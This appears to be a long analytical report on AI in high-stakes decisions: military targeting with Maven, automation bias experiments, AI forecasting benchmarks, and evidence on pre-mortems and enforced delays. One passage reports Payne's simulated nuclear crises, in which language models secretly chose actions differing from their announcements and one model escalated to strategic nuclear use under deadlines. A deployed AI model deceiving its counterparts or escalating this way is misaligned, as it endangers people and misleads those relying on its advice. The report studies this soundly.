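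It's less clear that the AI tool caused the haste. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven made such an order easier to carry out, but a military can rush without AI.

The number of targets matters as well. Suppose one target in 500 depends on a record as badly out of date as this one. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make such a mistake about every five days, and one that strikes 1,000 will make about two a day. A tool that raises the number of strikes tenfold therefore has to cut the error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same.

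Learning from the mistake took much longer than making new lists. A pilot in Boyd's loop sees the result of each manoeuvre and adjusts. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week, but that the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. His sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, although this information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official disputed part of this account, saying that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

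### The case for faster analysis

Defenders of these tools argue that people make better decisions when machines do the sifting. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut work that took hours or even days to seconds, while people still decided what to strike and when. Harding, in *AI at war in Iran*, reports Cooper's argument alongside doubts from several experts. Henley quotes Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in DASH-3, who expected the tools to free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

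A machine might also have caught the Minab error. Albergotti points out that an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything that doesn't match. After the strike, Palantir built a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. These checks use the speed that worries critics to verify targets.

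The defenders are right that speed leaves time for a lot of checking. Suppose preparing a target used to take two staff hours and now takes five minutes. For 1,000 targets, that saves more than 1,900 hours. Spending an extra half hour on each target to look for signs of civilian use would take 500 of those hours.

They have less evidence that commanders use the time this way. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the RUSI think tank, told Harding that the faster tempo had put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. In Iran, at least some of the time saved seems to have gone into a larger opening attack. Whether commanders could have kept some of it for review depends partly on their orders, which the software doesn't determine.

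### Do people check the machine?

Having a person make the final decision helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, another think tank, warned in Harding's article that this bias could turn the approval of targets into a formality.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested future officers for this bias. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with a survey of the public from 2022. The public sample consisted of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. After five practice rounds, each person went through ten rounds like this:

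1. **Identify.** The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail, some of which might be hidden.
2. **Receive advice.** An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" recommended an answer. The description said that the adviser had extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was correct.
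3. **Reconsider.** The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In some rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answers. In the others, cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for the public. Both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an extensively tested AI and least often when it came from a human analyst still in training. But the differences between kinds of adviser were not statistically significant in the comparable public sample.

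The nine-point gap is encouraging for the army, but part of it may reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than better judgement about AI. The cadets classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system, so changing an answer isn't necessarily bias. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helps, but say they can't prove it.

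The cadets also had more moderate expectations of AI. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for it, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people. Among the public, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed.

The experiment can't show how much time pressure matters, because everyone who received advice also faced a time limit, and the harder rounds combined tight limits with hidden features. A direct test would give people the same advice on the same pictures, with and without a deadline. In the 2025 pilot study, people's checks sometimes looked inadequate under time pressure, which suggests an effect, but the study was too small to measure it well.

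Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A tool with a 97% success rate might therefore get less scrutiny than one with 70%. The 97% tool could still be the better choice. If nobody checked its plans, 3% of those used would be flawed, compared with 4% for the 70% tool and an officer who catches nine in ten flawed plans. But the 97% tool had carefully prepared data, and an officer who has stopped checking won't notice when the data go out of date.

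People can also trust a machine too little, especially under stress. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification, according to Kahn and colleagues. The War Zone reports that in a US military test several years ago, a fighter pilot was convinced an AI assistant would endanger him and switched it off before it could help. Telling officers to distrust AI advice could prevent some disasters but cause others, so they need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong.

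### What a deadline does

Deadlines can also change what a decision-maker wants to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in games loosely based on the Cold War. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

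Each turn, a model assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

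Nine games had no explicit deadline and 12 did. Claude won all of its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. Payne describes one model, which must be GPT-5.2 given the win rates, as apparently passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Across all the games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

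The percentages come from very few games. Combined with the overall records, they imply that Claude won six of six games without a deadline and two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time for each model. The scenarios also differed in their stakes, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Win rates also don't measure how far the fighting escalated.

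Simulated play can't show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons under a deadline. The games put no real cities at risk, included no cabinet or military staff to debate the decision, and always produced a winner. Real governments deliberate in groups. Kennedy's advisers, whose meetings during the Cuban missile crisis fill 43 hours of recordings, could change the options through discussion as well as choose between them. Payne also cites a 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the US and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's results are better evidence of the advice a government might get from these models, and he argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

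However, a deadline could have the same effect on people, because it removes the benefit of waiting. Suppose a side is losing a crisis. Escalating has a 40% chance of a win worth 100 and a 60% chance of a disaster worth −50, so it is worth 10 on average. If the crisis has no fixed end, the other side could still make a mistake or agree to a deal. Waiting may then be worth 20, which makes it better than escalating. If the crisis will be settled tonight, waiting is worth nothing and escalating is the better bet.

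Faster analysis wouldn't change that choice, because the losing side would only make it sooner. The analysis could help if it showed that escalation was less likely to succeed than the side had thought. With these numbers, escalating stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below one in three. Postponing the deadline could also help, by restoring some of the value of waiting.

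## How far ahead can AI forecasts be trusted?

A patient tool might forecast a 15% chance that a developer's rival will still hold a clear lead in three years. Before relying on that number, the developer would want to know how accurate the tool's forecasts usually are. Researchers can judge this fairly well for forecasts a few weeks or months ahead, but not yet for forecasts several years ahead, because capable AI forecasters are too new.

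### Keeping score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The 15% forecast scores 0.15² = 0.0225 if the rival loses its lead and 0.85² = 0.7225 if the rival keeps it. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

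The formula gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 15% chance of happening can expect an average score of 0.1275 from saying 15%, and a worse score of 0.15 from saying 0% or 30%.

A single score means very little, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen, so researchers average scores over many questions. They also need a baseline, because some sets of questions are much easier than others. If only 12% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 12% every time will get a good-looking score of about 0.106 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

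This kind of scoring is slow for long-range forecasts. In ten years, a forecaster can complete about 520 rounds of forecasting, checking and improving if each question resolves in a week, but only one if each takes ten years. Asking a thousand ten-year questions at once would help only when they resolve, and a single war or financial crisis might change hundreds of the answers together.

If forecasters predict in 2026 whether an event will happen by 2036, a "yes" can be confirmed as soon as the event happens, but a "no" can't be confirmed until 2036. Anyone who scored only the settled questions in 2030 would therefore find that every answer was "yes", and the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities would look best.

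### Level with the experts over a few months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which keeps asking AI systems new questions and scores their answers as events unfold. Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from market questions, which are taken from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. ForecastBench compares the AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

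AI has quickly caught up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model in the sample, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). As recently as April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 0.039 to 0.059. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had narrowly passed the superforecasters' median on market questions. Several systems were also statistically tied with the superforecasters overall. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

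The comparison is indirect, though, because the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the institute warns that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters' record also includes only 57 resolved market questions, which together count for as much as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair.

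Part of some models' scores may also come from human forecasts. When GPT-4.5's prompt included the current market forecast, the model returned exactly that figure for 26 of 122 questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and bots more directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. In the 2026 results, they still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so only the best bots have caught up. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

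On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, so it probably rewards updating quickly as well as foresight. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting firm, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

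The results from all of these contests come mainly from short-range forecasts. The cup lasts four months. ForecastBench's questions look from a week to ten years ahead, but according to Good Judgment, those resolved by spring 2026 were mostly the shortest-range ones. AI has therefore matched experts on forecasts weeks or months ahead.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares the accuracy of language models with that of prediction markets, where people bet on events, at different times up to three hours before the outcome. Both generally became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the market well in advance, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected news faster. The models' early lead is limited evidence for using AI in long-range work, because language models that can forecast at all are only a few years old and can't have been tested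 a decade ahead. Early market prices may also be poor simply because few people have traded.

### Twenty-five years later

Most past long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that many were too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast may depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits questions from 1988 and 1997 that became fully answerable only in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

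| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Growth in error per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years, they also easily beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and always giving the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Being a specialist made no difference on borders.

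This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, and it is fragile. The five nuclear changes came from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which were counted in both years. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had built a bomb and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Most participants made all their nuclear judgements in about an hour, so the study measured quick guesses about the distant future. It can't show what weeks of deliberation would have added, which is the benefit a patient tool is meant to provide.

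An AI system that learns from questions that resolve quickly may pick up habits that fail over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month. Betting against it is right 99% of the time over one month, but the chance that it happens within ten years is 70%.

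Forecasts of AI progress may already suffer from this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, it reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) that year. Forecasters usually start from the historical rate and adjust it slightly, which works well on most subjects but perhaps not on AI. Alternatively, advances in AI may be so closely linked that these errors amount to a single large error, and forecasters may do better from now on. There are too few independent cases to tell which explanation is right.

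Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster on questions about borders, where specialists had no advantage even at short range. Nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds for AI forecasts. If it does, a system that beats simple rules on five-month questions about chip exports deserves more trust on a five-year question about them than a system that doesn't.

### Does AI improve only where feedback is quick?

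Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, gives a more general reason for doubt. He finds AI surprisingly unhelpful outside fields such as coding and mathematics, even though it is already faster and cheaper than people and has broader knowledge than any of them. For example, he can't give it a paper from a field he doesn't know and get a verdict he trusts. He was commenting on an essay by Forethought, a research organisation, about how AI could change the way people decide what to believe.

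Dai thinks AI will improve unevenly because of how it is trained. When software can check answers, a developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforce whatever works. A computer program can be run against a set of tests, but there is no comparable test for philosophy or long-term strategy. Dai expects developers to extend this kind of training wherever they can, for instance to the hard sciences and short-term action, while other subjects lag behind. He also counts manipulating people among the skills with quick feedback. If he is right, a developer in a race will get better at building things and acting quickly before it gets much better at judging where its actions lead.

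The forecasting results only partly support Dai. Forecasts of world events, unlike code, usually can't be checked for weeks. Yet AI went from clearly losing to professionals in mid-2025 to nearly tying them a year later, so it can improve quickly on some subjects where Dai would expect it to lag. But every question in these contests has an answer that software can score. Such outcomes matter all the more for training because, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) points out, correct examples of step-by-step forecasting are hard to obtain. AI also drew level first on dataset questions, which have the fastest feedback and the most data, in May 2026, although it did the same on market questions only two months later.

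Dai's argument fits better where answers are harder to score. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another happens, which is often what a decision-maker wants to know. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Good Judgment reports that leading models struggle even to write clear forecasting questions on complex topics, and that in its trials they assumed data that didn't exist. The first result is old for such a fast-moving field, and the second comes from a competitor, but both are consistent with Dai's argument.

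A reply in the same discussion predicts that models will get better at monitoring their own thinking, which could help on every subject. That may be true, but confirming it for long-range strategy would still take years.

### Substitutes for waiting

Firms that build forecasting bots can get quicker feedback by asking them about a period that is already over. They give a bot a snapshot of old information, ask what happened next, then change the instructions and run the same question again as often as they like. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, for example, tests its system on 400 past ForecastBench questions.

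A model tested on past events may have already learned the outcomes from its training data. If that data runs up to 2026, it probably covers the main events of 2016 to 2025, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't remove what it learned. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which compares models with prediction markets, therefore separates its results by when each model's training data ended.

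A stricter method is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of historical text, with a knowledge cut-off of 1913. They also wrote a test of 2,344 events to check the model's knowledge and whether any information from after 1913 had leaked in. Researchers could ask such a model about 1923 or 1938 and score its answers today.

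However, this model is small by current standards and was trained on relatively little text, so poor forecasts might show only that it is a weak model. History also provides few independent tests, because there are only eleven separate decades between 1913 and 2023, however many questions a researcher asks about each one. Someone could adjust a system until it did well on all eleven and still see it fail on the next.

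Games can provide more histories on which to test forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game and change only one thing. This lets them test conditional forecasts directly, but skill at predicting the game may not carry over to the real world.

Consistency checks need no history. Suppose an AI gives a 5% chance of a serious accident within one year and an 8% chance within ten. If the risk stayed at 5% a year, the ten-year figure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To reach 8%, the yearly risk has to fall to about 0.4% after the first year, and a user can ask why it would. People often make this mistake too, because they underestimate how fast risks add up. But a forecaster who gives 0% to everything would pass the check. Tetlock and colleagues point out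 that inconsistency can even improve a score when two errors cancel out. For example, someone who starts with too high a figure may score better by failing to raise it enough later.

Intermediate indicators provide evidence about a long-range forecast before it resolves. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of making a large chip purchase this year if it will keep its lead, and a 20% chance if it will lose it. Seeing the purchase would raise the 15% forecast that the rival keeps its lead to about 35%, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to about 8%. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes something similar for scenarios, using the parts that resolve early to help judge how far to trust the rest. But one purchase can't show whether the 60% and 20% estimates, which link the purchase to the lead, were right. Forethought accepts that tests on past events and consistency checks can't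 fully distinguish real foresight from a coherent story.

### Acting on an unproven forecast

A forecast of unknown accuracy can still help if the decision doesn't depend on the exact number. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million now and would prevent a loss of $100 million in ten years. Leaving interest aside, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the forecast is 40%, the developer can allow for a large error and still go ahead. If it is 12%, it is too close to 10% to decide the question, and the developer might take a smaller first step or look for more information. An action that nobody can undo requires a wider margin than one the developer can reverse when an indicator changes.

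The reasons behind a forecast may be more useful than the number. Forethought notes that scenario planning has always been more about stretching people's thinking than about prediction, and a list of ways events could go wrong is useful for a pre-mortem. Recording a forecast today will also help later users judge the tool.

AI makes forecasting much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting firm, costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a ministry could order a new ten-year forecast every morning. Most of the daily changes would probably be noise, and leaders who reacted to each one would be using a tool for patient deliberation to make fast decisions. Forethought warns that people may trust such tools too much, and an overconfident forecast that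 the stakes are enormous could encourage rivals to hurry.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting firm Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, although he had a commercial reason to claim otherwise. He treats his firm's AI as another professional forecaster whose view can improve his own. That seems about the right way to treat an AI's ten-year forecasts too, as long as users remember that it has no ten-year record.

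## Do pre-mortems and enforced delays improve decisions?

Researchers can test in an afternoon whether imagining failure or having to wait changes a decision, and they have done so fairly often. But they have usually measured something easier to measure than the quality of the decision, such as how confident people feel or how many problems they list.

### Supposing that the release has failed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the usual procedure. Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that can browse the web and run software by itself. The details of the example are invented, but the steps are Klein's:

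1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, which is two more weeks of tests and then a public release.
2. The leader announces that the release has failed spectacularly. The laboratory had to withdraw the model after nine days.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about. An engineer writes that the safety tests covered an earlier version of the model. A lawyer writes that nobody on duty at the weekend had the authority to withdraw it.
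4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan, such as repeating the tests on the final version.

Someone who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, so finding a good reason looks clever. Lenski's *Future-proof an agreement with a premortem* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says the main virtue of the exercise is that it "legitimizes doubts".

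Klein gives an example from a project to supply algorithms to military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein chose this example to promote his method, however, and nobody knows whether the problem would have come out without the pre-mortem.

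### Where the 30% comes from

Klein supports the method with a widely repeated claim that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". His source is *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which reported a set of experiments and called this way of thinking prospective hindsight.

Collins notes in *The premortem* that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened than when they treated it as something that might happen. But in their experiments, Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess how good the reasons were or whether they were correct. A team that would have listed 10 reasons might therefore list 13, and all three extra reasons could be wrong.

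It's also doubtful that looking back from the future is what helps, which is Lenski's tentative explanation. In their first experiment, Mitchell and her colleagues separately varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. The timing made little difference. Certainty had a strong effect, and people who explained an event presented as certain gave longer explanations with a larger share of specific happenings. A leader could probably get much of the benefit by telling the team that the release is definitely going to fail and asking why, without having them imagine looking back on it.

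### Less confident, but no better informed?

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the whole pre-mortem method against other ways of examining a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions, which included a pre-mortem, listing pros and cons, listing only cons, and critiquing the plan. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group.

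Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with a more mundane plan, in which a university gives everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Of 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group. An experiment of that size would probably miss anything but a large difference, so this is weak evidence that the two methods work equally well.

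Lowering people's confidence improves their forecasts only if they were overconfident. Suppose a team gives its plan a 90% chance of success, and a pre-mortem lowers that estimate to 70%. If similar plans succeed 60% of the time, the team's expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, falls from 0.33 to 0.25. If they succeed 95% of the time, it rises from 0.05 to 0.11. In both cases, the plan's chance of success stays the same unless the team changes the plan.

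People are often too optimistic about new undertakings, so a drop in confidence is probably a move in the right direction in most cases. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) make roughly this argument for prospective hindsight in their guide to reducing bias, but add that it needs more research.

A team could also become less confident for unhelpful reasons. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi et al., 2021), a conference poster, summarises four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were also more inclined to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than the others to try to improve their results, such as by researching further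 or updating their prediction.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its staff might blame the imagined failure of a release on a rival copying the model, a regulator overreacting or a journalist being unfair. Those things might well happen, but the developer has more control over its own testing. The leader could ask that at least half of the reasons concern the team's own choices, although Gandhi's studies didn't test that remedy. The studies also involved individuals working on their own predictions and goals. In a team, a colleague who worked on a different part of the plan may be less willing to blame outside causes.

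### Better lists and better results

The most convincing evidence for groups comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or pre-mortems. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which risks the original planners had missed.

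A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the potentially catastrophic risks that had surprised people in the real project.

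That is much stronger evidence than a 30% longer list, because the panel judged quality and the participants were the sort of people who do this work. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, and nobody built the torpedo, so the panel couldn't check whether the plans it preferred would have worked better.

A little evidence comes from plans that people carried out. In one experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a pre-mortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less prone to fixation, and they took no longer to plan or act. This is about the closest the research comes to showing that pre-mortems improve outcomes. It also suggests that a pre-mortem doesn't have to slow down a team that would have reviewed its plan anyway. However, the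 exercises were short and there were few teams.

The evidence from longer projects is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams (68 people in total) that each did a pre-mortem early in a year-long project to make a game. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branches, but few teams simplified their games in response.

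A company about to release a model could have the same problem. Adding a monitoring system lets everyone keep what they wanted, while removing a feature or postponing the launch means someone has to give something up. A pre-mortem can show a team that its plan is too ambitious, but it doesn't make anyone less attached to the plan.

Organisations that use pre-mortems seem to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that work at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It credited the technique with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. The reviewers were assessing a practice that their own industry had adopted, so their review is better evidence that pre-mortems are workable than that they beat the alternatives.

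Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in the US government, warn of problems that a student experiment wouldn't reveal. News of a pre-mortem may leak and weaken support for the strategy. Some participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan, or drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their pre-mortems in a trusted group and without a written record. This probably makes people more candid, but it also prevents anyone from checking later which warnings were right.

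### Can a language model do the imagining?

A language model can quickly list many reasons for a failed release. However, the experiments above all tested people who imagined the failure themselves, so they don't show how well a model's list would work. *InvThink* (2025) applies pre-mortem reasoning to language models to make them safer, by having the model consider how an answer could cause harm before writing it. Even if this works very well, it doesn't show that a model can help a team fix its plan, because the method concerns the model's own replies.

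AI could plausibly help with pre-mortems. A model can raise problems without the risk an employee takes in annoying the project manager, and it can draw on failures in industries that nobody in the room has worked in. It could also anonymously collect people's reasons the project might fail and combine the duplicates, which might encourage candour while still keeping a record.

Klein's example depended on getting people to reveal what they already knew, and a model can't list a shortcut that the developers have kept to themselves. The game developers also had enough reasons already. Checking a hundred AI-written reasons at ten minutes each would take the team almost 17 hours, and it may be tempted to stop after reading the first five.

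Researchers could test this with a version of the torpedo experiment. Some teams would write their own reasons, some would receive a model's list, and some would write their own before seeing the model's. The researchers would count how many of the real project's overlooked risks each team found and acted on. They would need a case that wasn't in the model's training data, because the model could otherwise repeat the risks from that data. Tests of AI forecasters on past events can mislead for the same reason.

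### A second answer the next day

A delay can help even people who are already calm. When people answer a question, they use only some of what they know. If they answer it again later, they may remember different things and make a different mistake. Soll and colleagues report that averaging one person's two answers typically improves accuracy about half as much as averaging two people's answers.

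Averaging two guesses helps whenever one is too high and the other too low. Suppose an analyst guesses that a rival will need 26 weeks to finish a model, then guesses 16 weeks a few days later, and the truth is 20. The guesses are wrong by six weeks and four weeks, but their average, 21, is wrong by only one. If the second guess had been 24, the average would have been 25, which is wrong by five weeks, the same as the average error of the two guesses.

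The analyst may not need to wait. In another method that Soll and colleagues describe, people make a guess, assume it is wrong, and guess again. This resembles a pre-mortem, applied to a number instead of a plan. The benefit seems to come from bringing different evidence to mind, and a delay is only one way to do that.

More time is unlikely to help someone who is using the wrong method. Soll and colleagues make a similar point about paying people for correct answers. Payment can help when people lack effort or attention, but those who rely on a mistaken theory may just apply it with more effort. A leadership team that spends three more weeks studying outdated intelligence about its rival might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

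### Waiting before answering an unfair offer

Delay can also change how people respond to each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones because they find them insulting.

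In *Let Me Sleep on It*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes before responding to an offer. These players accepted 60–80% of low offers, compared with fewer than 20% among players who responded without the delay.

Cooling-off periods seem to work in some circumstances but not others. *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) reports a large internet experiment with a 24-hour delay. The delay reduced the rejection of unfair offers when players were dividing tickets for a lottery with several large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. It would therefore be rash to assume that a delay would help in a dispute between two AI companies.

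Accepting more low offers isn't necessarily a better decision, either. The player who accepts leaves with more money, but a reputation for rejecting unfair offers may lead other people to make fairer ones. If a rival seems to break an informal agreement to slow down, a ten-minute wait might stop a developer from retaliating in anger over a misunderstanding. But if the rival expects the developer to calm down and accept a breach, it has less reason to keep its word.

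A cooling-off period can also come after a decision. Soll and colleagues cite a US rule that gives people three days to cancel most door-to-door purchases of more than $25. The rule works because customers can return the goods. A developer could use a similar rule for a model that runs only on its own computers, but not for one whose files people have already downloaded.

### Thinking before seeing the machine's answer

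Enforced reflection may be more useful for countering automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too easily, which the West Point experiment tested. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of doing this with 199 people, who had to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

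These designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose its tools based on staff preferences might drop the most effective safeguard first.

People who have committed to an answer can become too reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not make the task take longer.

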